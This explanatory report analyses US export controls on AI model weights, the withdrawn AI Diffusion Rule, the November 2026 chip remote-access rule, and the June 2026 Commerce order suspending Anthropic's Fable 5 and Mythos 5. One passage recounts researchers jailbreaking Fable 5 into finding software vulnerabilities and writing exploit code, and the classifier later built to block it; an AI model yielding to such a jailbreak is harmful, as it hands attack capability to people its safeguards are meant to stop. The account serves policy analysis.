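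Paragraph 14 covered general security. The data centre had to meet standards in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding level for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

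Paragraph 15, which dealt specifically with AI, required the operator to keep weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used and to log how people used its systems. The operator also had to cap the rate at which data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with unescorted access to the servers and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. Anyone who had worked for a private company based in one of those places needed extra vetting. BIS set no requirements on the nationality of a laboratory's permanent staff. Work history is probably a better guide to divided loyalties than nationality, but it is also easier to hide.

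### Hosted access

BIS put no new limit on hosted access because it aimed to control where weights and large groups of chips were located. It argued that leaving apps and APIs open would spread the benefits of AI, and that limiting weights would reduce the risks to national security.

The argument is that someone with only API access cannot easily remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can cut off that access, whereas a person who has copied the weights keeps the model for good. BIS also recognised that American companies might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, which helps to explain why the licence exception covered data centres outside the partner countries.

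In paragraph 7, BIS also assured operators of data centres abroad that it would not prohibit them from offering API access or renting out computers to run models unless it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The operators still had to follow the older rules on prohibited uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

### Following one file

Now suppose the California laboratory sends its 1.1 × 10²⁶ weights to four recipients.

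The laboratory can use License Exception AIA for its own subsidiary in London without applying for a licence, because the subsidiary is in a partner country and its parent is American. From the wording of the exception, the storage conditions seem to apply even in Britain, though paragraph 8 suggests they were meant mainly for facilities outside the partner countries. If the London facility doesn't meet the conditions, the laboratory can apply for a licence and expect approval.

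Next, the laboratory sends a copy to a data centre in Abu Dhabi that an American cloud company owns and runs. The United Arab Emirates is neither a partner nor in D:5, and the recipient has its headquarters in the United States, so the exception applies as long as the facility meets the security conditions. The cloud company can run the model for local customers and fine-tune it within the 2.75 × 10²⁵ limit. It could not have taken over the later training that the laboratory originally did, because that would have counted as partly training a 4E091 model.

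An Emirati company in the same city then asks for its own copy. Even if its data centre has identical physical security, the company does not qualify for the exception because of where it is headquartered, and BIS would presume that it should deny a licence. Opening an office in London would not help. The company can still use the model over the internet or pay the American operator for a fine-tuned version, but the operator would have to keep the fine-tuned weights.

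A Chinese company faces the same presumption of denial. Its subsidiary in Singapore or Germany would face it too, because the ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If the company had a subsidiary in California that trained its own model on rented chips, red flag 28 would apply. An American company could use the exception to store the weights in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but not in China.

On paper, BIS treated requests for weights from the Emirati and Chinese companies alike. The rule distinguished between them more clearly on chips, which the Emirati company could obtain up to certain quotas. BIS set quotas partly to prevent companies that could not get the weights of the most advanced models from training such models themselves.

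### Why 10²⁶, and was it a good measure?

BIS used training compute to judge which weights were dangerous. Training compute generally rises with performance, and developers budget it in advance. Researchers disagree about whether to spend extra compute on more weights or more data, but either choice raises the total compute counted.

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations largely because it thought a lower one would not work, since weights below that level were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had comparable models. It also reported that technical experts across the government expected the next generation of models, at around 10²⁶ operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. BIS acknowledged that models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities", so the threshold marked where BIS believed it could still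 act rather than where models become dangerous.

Critics could point to DeepSeek, which had needed far less compute than its American rivals. If better methods can replace that much compute, some very capable models will never come near the threshold. Sytsma (2026) later made this argument more generally in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, using an economic model for RAND. Once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, and more actors find it worth acquiring. The model is deliberately simplified and does not test any particular rule, but its results suggest that a fixed threshold would become less effective over time.

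BIS might have accepted much of this. It expected foreign developers to keep producing more powerful models, and it argued that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. Its stated aim was for each new generation of models to spread in stages, so that people had time to understand the risks and develop protections. A threshold that covers only the newest models suits that aim reasonably well, but it is much less suited to keeping a given capability, such as help with a biological weapon, away from terrorists permanently.

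*The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the scope of the control, objecting that BIS tried to control weights and then exempted most of them. BIS did this intentionally, because it wanted to leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. The harder problem is that the exemption for published weights applied no matter how dangerous a model was. A developer needed a licence to send a powerful model to one trusted company in Warsaw, but could publish the same weights for the whole world without one.

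CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the rule gave countries outside the partner group a reason to turn to open-source AI. If a company there trained an advanced model on US-controlled chips, the weights became subject to US export controls unless the company published them. China, through DeepSeek and other projects, could present itself as the patron of open-source development. CSIS expected these countries to drift slowly away from American influence and try to reduce their dependence on Washington, much as Western governments had tried to reduce theirs on China.

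The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* on the rule objected that American companies need their models to spread, because only worldwide use produces the usage data that developers need for further research. This objection is weaker against 4E091 than against the chip controls, because hosted access remained open and a developer learns more from customers who use its own servers than from those who run a private copy of the weights.

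Some of the companies the rule would have bound supported it. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, told the government that the framework could extend the American lead by keeping powerful AI infrastructure from China and letting the United States set standards. But Anthropic focused mainly on chips and did little to answer the CSIS objection. Under 4E091, a company in a country outside the partner group could remove its weights from US control by publishing them, which would also make them available to every government and terrorist group the rule was meant to stop.

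## Why was that rule withdrawn, and which controls took its place?

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officers not to apply it, and the agency promised to replace it later. But the rule's text, including the entry for model weights, stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, in a rule that is mostly about chips in foreign data centres and adds no new controls on weights.

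### The case against the rule

BIS complained that the rule had "stifled American innovation", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. According to the research firm Kharon, it also objected that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Neither complaint is specific to weights. The second applies most to the chip quotas, which would have limited how many large data centres a country could build. Because BIS used the same list of partners for chips and weights, it also applies to weights, though less strongly.

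American companies and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). However, WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes a split in the industry between leaders who expected the United States to lose its competitive advantage under the rule and others who welcomed limits on what adversaries could get. Anthropic supported the rule, but even it wrote mainly about chips.

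The timing also suggests that chips and data centres mattered most. BIS made its announcement during President Trump's trip to the Middle East, where the heads of several American companies were looking to expand their AI investments. None of the Gulf states was on the list of partners.

Some critics, such as CSIS and the Cato Institute, objected to the weights control itself. But their objections were a small part of the debate, and BIS would probably have dropped the rule even without them. A new weights control would have fitted badly with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the plan calls for exporting the whole American "AI technology stack", including models, to willing allies.

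### The guidance of May 2025

BIS issued three guidance documents on the day of the announcement. In one, BIS warned that the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been developed or produced in violation of US export controls, so anyone who bought or used them might also be breaking the law. Another listed warning signs for sellers of advanced chips, such as a buyer who gives only a residential address, or a cloud company that can't confirm that its customers are headquartered outside China.

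The remaining document, a policy statement, is the most relevant to weights because it deals with training. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the activities that might need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to someone who will use them to train a model for a party headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China;
- transferring chips within a foreign country, or changing their use there, for the same purpose;
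- any "support" for such training by a US person, including work under a contract or as an employee.

All of these controls apply only if the supplier or US person has "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not normally meet that condition.

Export law defines knowledge broadly, though, to include being aware that something is highly probable. WilmerHale pointed out that the guidance, although not a regulation, could itself give companies that knowledge. Once BIS has told the industry that training models for these parties could help military intelligence, a company will find it harder to claim it didn't know. BIS also warned foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule. Foreign organisations on that list need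 a licence to receive American items.

The provision on support covers skill, which 4E091 did not. For example, an American engineer may need a licence to fix a failing training run in Singapore for a customer she knows works for Chinese military intelligence, even if she sends no files and brings no equipment.

Under red flag 28 in the Diffusion Rule, a cloud company was supposed to ask whether its customer meant to export the finished model. The policy statement instead requires the company to consider who the training is for and how they will use the model.

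### Still law, but not enforced

BIS could tell its officers to ignore the Diffusion Rule, but it could not remove the rule with a press release. The wording of its announcement differed on this point between the web page, where Commerce "announced" a rescission, and the PDF, dated a day earlier, where it "initiated" one.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to strike the rule down. Commerce replied that it had only begun the rescission process and was telling the public how it meant to use its discretion in the meantime.

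In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May, the GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But the order to stop enforcement applied to every company and did not depend on any further step, so the GAO treated the order itself as a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It also found that the Diffusion Rule remained "legally in effect".

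4E091 was therefore on the control list from January 2025 until 19 November 2026. Harvard Law Review wrote in June 2026 as if the entry had never existed, but Tech Policy Press correctly described it as a requirement that BIS was not enforcing.

If the California laboratory from the earlier examples had sent the Emirati company the weights of its model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in June 2026, it would still have needed a licence, which BIS would have presumed it should refuse. BIS had, however, told its officers not to enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury nonetheless advised exporters, including exporters of weights, to keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case, which for this export would run until June 2031. General Prohibition 10 also bars people from dealing in an item they know was exported illegally, so a company that later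 stored or serviced the weights might also have been at risk.

The laboratory would have had a strong defence, because it had relied on a public statement by the agency that enforces the law. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, concluded that the GAO's decision did not change the status quo for exporters. Prosecution always looked very unlikely. Still, the regulations did not give a company certainty before it sent its most valuable file abroad.

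The incomplete withdrawal caused more trouble for chip exporters. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices in other countries. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had merged this requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters were unsure whether the older one still applied.

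The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered more than a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. The older requirement still applied, though BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had. By then, Chinese AI companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia may have been buying the best American chips for almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable count of these purchases. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) cites the guidance as evidence that American firms had made illicit sales, but the guidance doesn't establish that any particular sale took place.

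For chips, BIS could at least fall back on the 2023 rule. It had no earlier control on weights to return to.

BIS was slow to rescind the rule formally. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Its regulatory plan called for the rescission by 30 September, the end of the 2026 fiscal year, but BIS missed that date by seven weeks.

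### The November 2026 rule

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that removed 4E091, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

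Its main purpose is to close a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips anywhere in the world, but it could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia without one. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

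BIS attached the new requirement to the chips rather than simply reversing that position. Under § 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will consider applications case by case.

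"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit equals about 760 H100s, or fewer newer chips.

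That is not much for training a frontier model. Even if each of the 760 chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the H100's peak, they would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for weights. BIS's limit therefore covers even rentals too small to produce a 4E091 model in any useful time. Below the limit, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run models or train smaller ones.

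Data centres count as linked if their operators network them to share resources and work as one. A company therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across several connected sites. Splitting a large run among rented sites with unconnected operators would be difficult, because the chips constantly exchange results and can't easily do so without the kind of link that BIS counts. Morrison Foerster sees the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as two of the main points for companies to raise in public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

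The requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, that change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In the rule, BIS also made claims about whether some of these older arrangements were lawful, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

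Besides the control on data centres, BIS imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The licence requirement is much narrower than the worldwide system of 2025. BIS had also become more flexible about some chips going directly to China. Under terms published in January in the Federal Register (2026), it would consider certain exports case by case, provided that shipments of a product to China and Macau were at most half of those to American customers and that the recipient screened out unauthorised remote users.

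The stated aim of the November rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. BIS has thus moved from controlling model weights to controlling access to the chips used to train them. This is easier to administer in some ways, because an exporter no longer has to count training operations, trace where synthetic data came from or find out how good the best open-weight model is. The exporter does need to know how many chips a customer will use and who owns the customer, and ownership can be hard to establish when the owner is hiding behind a chain of companies.

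A control on the means of training doesn't stop anyone from transferring a model that already exists. If the California laboratory trains a model in Texas and emails the weights to Shenzhen, it exports no chips, so § 744.24 does not apply. The same seems true when a Chinese company's American subsidiary rents chips in Texas, trains its own model and sends the weights to its parent in China, because BIS aimed the new rule at data centres overseas. BIS had written red flag 28 for this case, but that warning depended on the 4E091 control.

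### What still applies to weights in December 2026

Model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. If they count as technology or software under the general definitions and no other entry covers them, they fall into EAR99, the class for unlisted items. Most exports in that class need no licence.

The California laboratory could now send its weights to its London subsidiary, the American data centre in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company without a licence, unless one of the general controls described below applied. It could also send them to an ordinary Chinese company on the same terms, even though BIS works hard to keep that company from getting the chips. The special rule for foreign-made weights depended on 4E091, so it no longer applied to the French developer who trained a model in Paris on US-controlled chips. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the equivalent rule for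 chips.

Several general controls can still require a licence:

- **End use.** A licence is necessary if the exporter knows that the recipient will use the weights for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in ways that Part 744 of the EAR covers.
- **End user.** Companies on the Entity List generally cannot receive items subject to the EAR without a licence.
- **Destination.** Embargoes on countries such as Iran and Cuba cover most unlisted items too.
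- **Support.** US persons may need a licence to help with prohibited uses, even if they export nothing themselves.

The control on end users may soon become stricter. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending it to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, an exporter does not need a licence to send weights to a listed company's subsidiary just because of who owns it, but an exporter who knows that the subsidiary will pass the weights to its parent cannot rely on this.

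These controls depend heavily on what the exporter knows. The intended use of weights is especially hard to know, because the same file can run a customer-service chatbot or help an intelligence agency sort intercepted messages, and the recipient doesn't have to decide which before the transfer. 4E091 had avoided this problem by requiring a licence whatever the recipient planned to do.

BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company through an is-informed letter. Commerce sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, requiring a licence for exports of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce cited the provision on military-intelligence uses and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The analyst Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the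 administration was introducing new controls on models while declining to enforce existing ones.

The Act would let BIS put weights back on the control list, and in May 2025 WilmerHale was watching for a new control on closed weights, or even the first control on open weights. The November rule included neither, and no public proposal for either appears to be pending. For now, a letter is the quickest way to control a particular model's weights. Rozenshtein criticised the Anthropic letter as "standardless", which is a serious objection for other developers. Under 4E091, a company could count its training operations to work out whether it needed a licence, but a confidential letter to a competitor gives it no such test, even if its own model is just as capable.

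## Is using a model over the internet an export?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide two of its AI models to any foreign person without a licence. The people affected were mostly customers with hosted access, who never receive a model's weights. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, before any court could decide whether such access is an export.

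### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic offered the two versions separately because the model could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

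Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's chief executive told senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, about the research.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick included deemed exports, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United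 States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account Rozenshtein summarises, said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws.

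Anthropic later named eight models, some of them much weaker, that could all reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim, unlike Sacks's description, is specific enough for others to check.

### What changed before Commerce lifted it

On 26 June, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

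Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, Anthropic could give a foreign engineer at an approved company the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which had more. This seems backwards if the danger lay in the model, but it makes sense if Commerce was choosing which users to trust. Semafor also reports that officials worried about a Mythos partner's close links to China, a much more conventional export-control concern than a jailbreak. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

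On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

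Anthropic also made commitments, which Lutnick cited, to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how to release current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The exact terms of the commitments are not public, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

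Anthropic changed what the model would do for all users, without finding a way to tell foreign users from American ones. Commerce then dropped the licence requirement rather than granting licences under it. The episode had little to do with nationality. In practice, the order gave the government leverage over how a company released a product. The government got similar influence over OpenAI by asking. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

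### The two legal authorities

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

The provision suits a model that is good at hacking. Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had a factual basis in the public record for seeing a risk, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, whatever their country or purpose. A Canadian accountant who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because the officer could open an account in Canada. That is a reasonable point about hosted services,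 but Lutnick did not make it in his letter, or explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section. They also asked whether the government had tested other companies' models against the same standard. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

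Even if Kessler is right, both provisions let BIS require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. They do not turn something else into an export. The main sentence of Lutnick's letter does not mention internet access. If letting someone use a model is not an export of the model, the letter, read literally, only stopped Anthropic from sharing things like the weights and code, and the company could have left its chat service running. Anthropic understood the order as a ban on all foreign access, and testing the literal reading would have been reckless because the company risked criminal penalties.

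### What BIS had told cloud companies

BIS had considered remote use of computers and software three times before, in advisory opinions that companies have relied on widely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered questions about cloud computing, where customers run their own programs on a provider's machines. It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. However, sending a customer non-public software or manuals could still be an export, and a provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

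In a 2011 opinion, BIS did not regard a cloud provider as making a deemed export when its foreign IT administrators might be able to see technical data that customers had stored, because the data were the customer's to export. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) covers the opinion in a guide to cloud computing and export law.

The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to the Anthropic case. It covered applications that customers use on a server without downloading them. Some contained encryption software that a company would have needed a licence to send to certain foreign governments. BIS found no basis for requiring a licence if those governments used the software on a server in the United States. The foreign user sends data to the server and receives processed data back, so nobody exports the software.

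A person who types a question into Fable 5 does much the same. The user sends text to the server and receives text back, while the weights stay on the server. If BIS had applied its 2014 reasoning in June 2026, it would have had to conclude that Anthropic was not exporting the model to its users.

Commerce has some room to argue. The opinions are replies to individual companies rather than regulations, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. In 2014 it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though there was no export of software. This caveat helps Commerce only if the model's answers contain controlled technology. BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, but the weights remain on the server whatever category they belong to.

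BIS has not withdrawn the position. The November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres narrows it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

### Can the answers carry the technology out?

Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will cite distillation to argue that giving a rival access to a model amounts to gradually transferring it. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models, so the company would find it awkward to dismiss this argument in court.

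The essay responds by drawing a comparison with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should. The comparison works well for users inside the United States but is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code is an export whether or not they reconstruct the source code.

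A better objection is that distillation takes a large number of questions. Someone who asks Fable 5 for help with a cover letter has not copied any useful part of the model. The risk of distillation is a poor reason to cut off everyone, though it might justify limits on bulk use or a licence requirement for customers who want to collect millions of answers.

Rozenshtein's theory avoids the problem by looking at individual answers. The EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a user in Warsaw asks for help with an attack tool and the model explains how to build one, the explanation could itself be controlled technology. The user would have received it, because it would be on the screen.

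This theory also identifies a difference between AI models and older cloud services. In 2009, BIS reasoned that a customer who exports the results of rented computing gets the main benefit of doing so, and that the provider is generally not the exporter. That reasoning fits a hosted spreadsheet well, since it returns the customer's own figures with some arithmetic done. It fits an AI model less well, because the answer can contain information from the provider's system that the customer never had.

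However, the theory covers only some answers. A recipe is not controlled technology, and neither is a textbook explanation of how encryption works, because published information is outside the EAR. Rozenshtein says that to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would need to argue that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the only way to block those is to block everything. The legal question would then depend largely on how well the safeguards worked.

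Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's order targets the models, not any kind of answer, and names no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. BIS has also said that potential access is not a release, and a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written. Mayer Brown adds that the statute covers information "necessary" for an item, while the EAR say "required". BIS reads "required" narrowly in many control-list entries, so a lot of ordinary programming advice would fall outside those entries even if it helped an attacker.

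Under the present rules, the more convincing view is that hosted access is not an export of the model, but that particular answers may be exports of technology. An order restricting such answers would have to describe which ones are forbidden.

The Treasury's sanctions powers may not allow a ban on access, even though American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The statute behind those powers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

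### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Among other things, it argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act.

The company dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. As of December 2026, the case is over, without a decision on whether hosted access is an export. Any future case may also end without a ruling, because Commerce can lift an order faster than a court is likely to rule on it.

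Congress could settle much of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. According to the text in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access has these elements:

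- a foreign person gains access to an item that is subject to US export jurisdiction;
- they do so through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- they are somewhere other than where the item is physically located;
- the Commerce secretary has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

A user in Warsaw and a foreign student in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia would both fit this description. A company could still argue that sending questions to a model is not "access" to its weights, but that argument would be much harder to win than under the present rules. The definition also covers negligent access, so a provider that failed to check its users might be liable even if it didn't know that some were foreign.

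The bill's supporters were at least as concerned with chips as with models. The House committee on competition with China praised it as a way to keep foreign adversaries from using AI chips through the cloud, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The bill would not control any model by itself, because BIS would first have to write regulations and keep the relevant committees informed.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access. The bill is good evidence of what the House thought in January but weaker evidence of what the 2018 Act means, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

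The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it there. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee. Neither bill appears to have advanced as of December 2026, and both will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January.

### How a nationality rule became a shutdown

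The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed the deemed-export rule around employers, who know their staff and have usually seen their immigration papers. Under older BIS guidance, an employer who is unsure of a person's status should request an advisory opinion, and officials then look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. An employer can do this for one engineer, but it would be impractical for every user of Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

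If Anthropic had 200 million users, it would have had to process about 37,000 a second to check them all within ninety minutes. A check that was 99.9% accurate would still have misjudged 200,000 people. Applying for licences would not have solved the problem either, because BIS handles only a tiny fraction of 200 million applications in a year.

To comply, Anthropic would have had to know both the nationality and the location of its users, because Lutnick's order covered exports to any destination as well as to any foreign person. On its wording, Anthropic also needed to cut off an American citizen who used Fable 5 on holiday in Paris.

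Shutting the model down for everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening. As a result, a rule about foreigners also cut off American companies, including those using the model to repair their own software. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

### What checks would a narrower order need?

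If Commerce wanted American users to keep their access, the provider would first need proof of each person's legal status. A citizen could show a U.S. passport, but a green-card holder has a foreign one and would need to show the card, and a refugee would need other papers. The provider would also have to match the document to the person, probably with a live photograph, and repeat some of these checks at login because people share accounts. An IP address indicates only a rough location, doesn't indicate nationality, and can be disguised with a virtual private network.

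Business customers are harder to screen. The provider would have to know where a company is incorporated and get it to certify which employees may use the model. But much of the traffic reaches the model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists API calls, internal tools with a model built in, and autonomous agents that pass on requests automatically. If a bank in Chicago puts Fable 5 inside its customer-service software, Anthropic can see the bank's account but not the nationality of the person asking about a mortgage. The bank would have to check its own users and keep records, and so would every contractor whose software relays the requests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also give customers access to Claude models, and they would need the same checks.

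All this would take months to build and would require ordinary people to hand over identity documents before using a chatbot. The November chip rule gave data centres 90 days, which would be a more realistic period than 90 minutes.

Commerce could also avoid checking individuals. The letter of 26 June approved organisations together with their foreign employees, so Anthropic needed only a list of names and each organisation could control its own logins. A headquarters test like the one in the chip rule would also work for businesses, but not for members of the public. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then at least know in advance which models might need controls.

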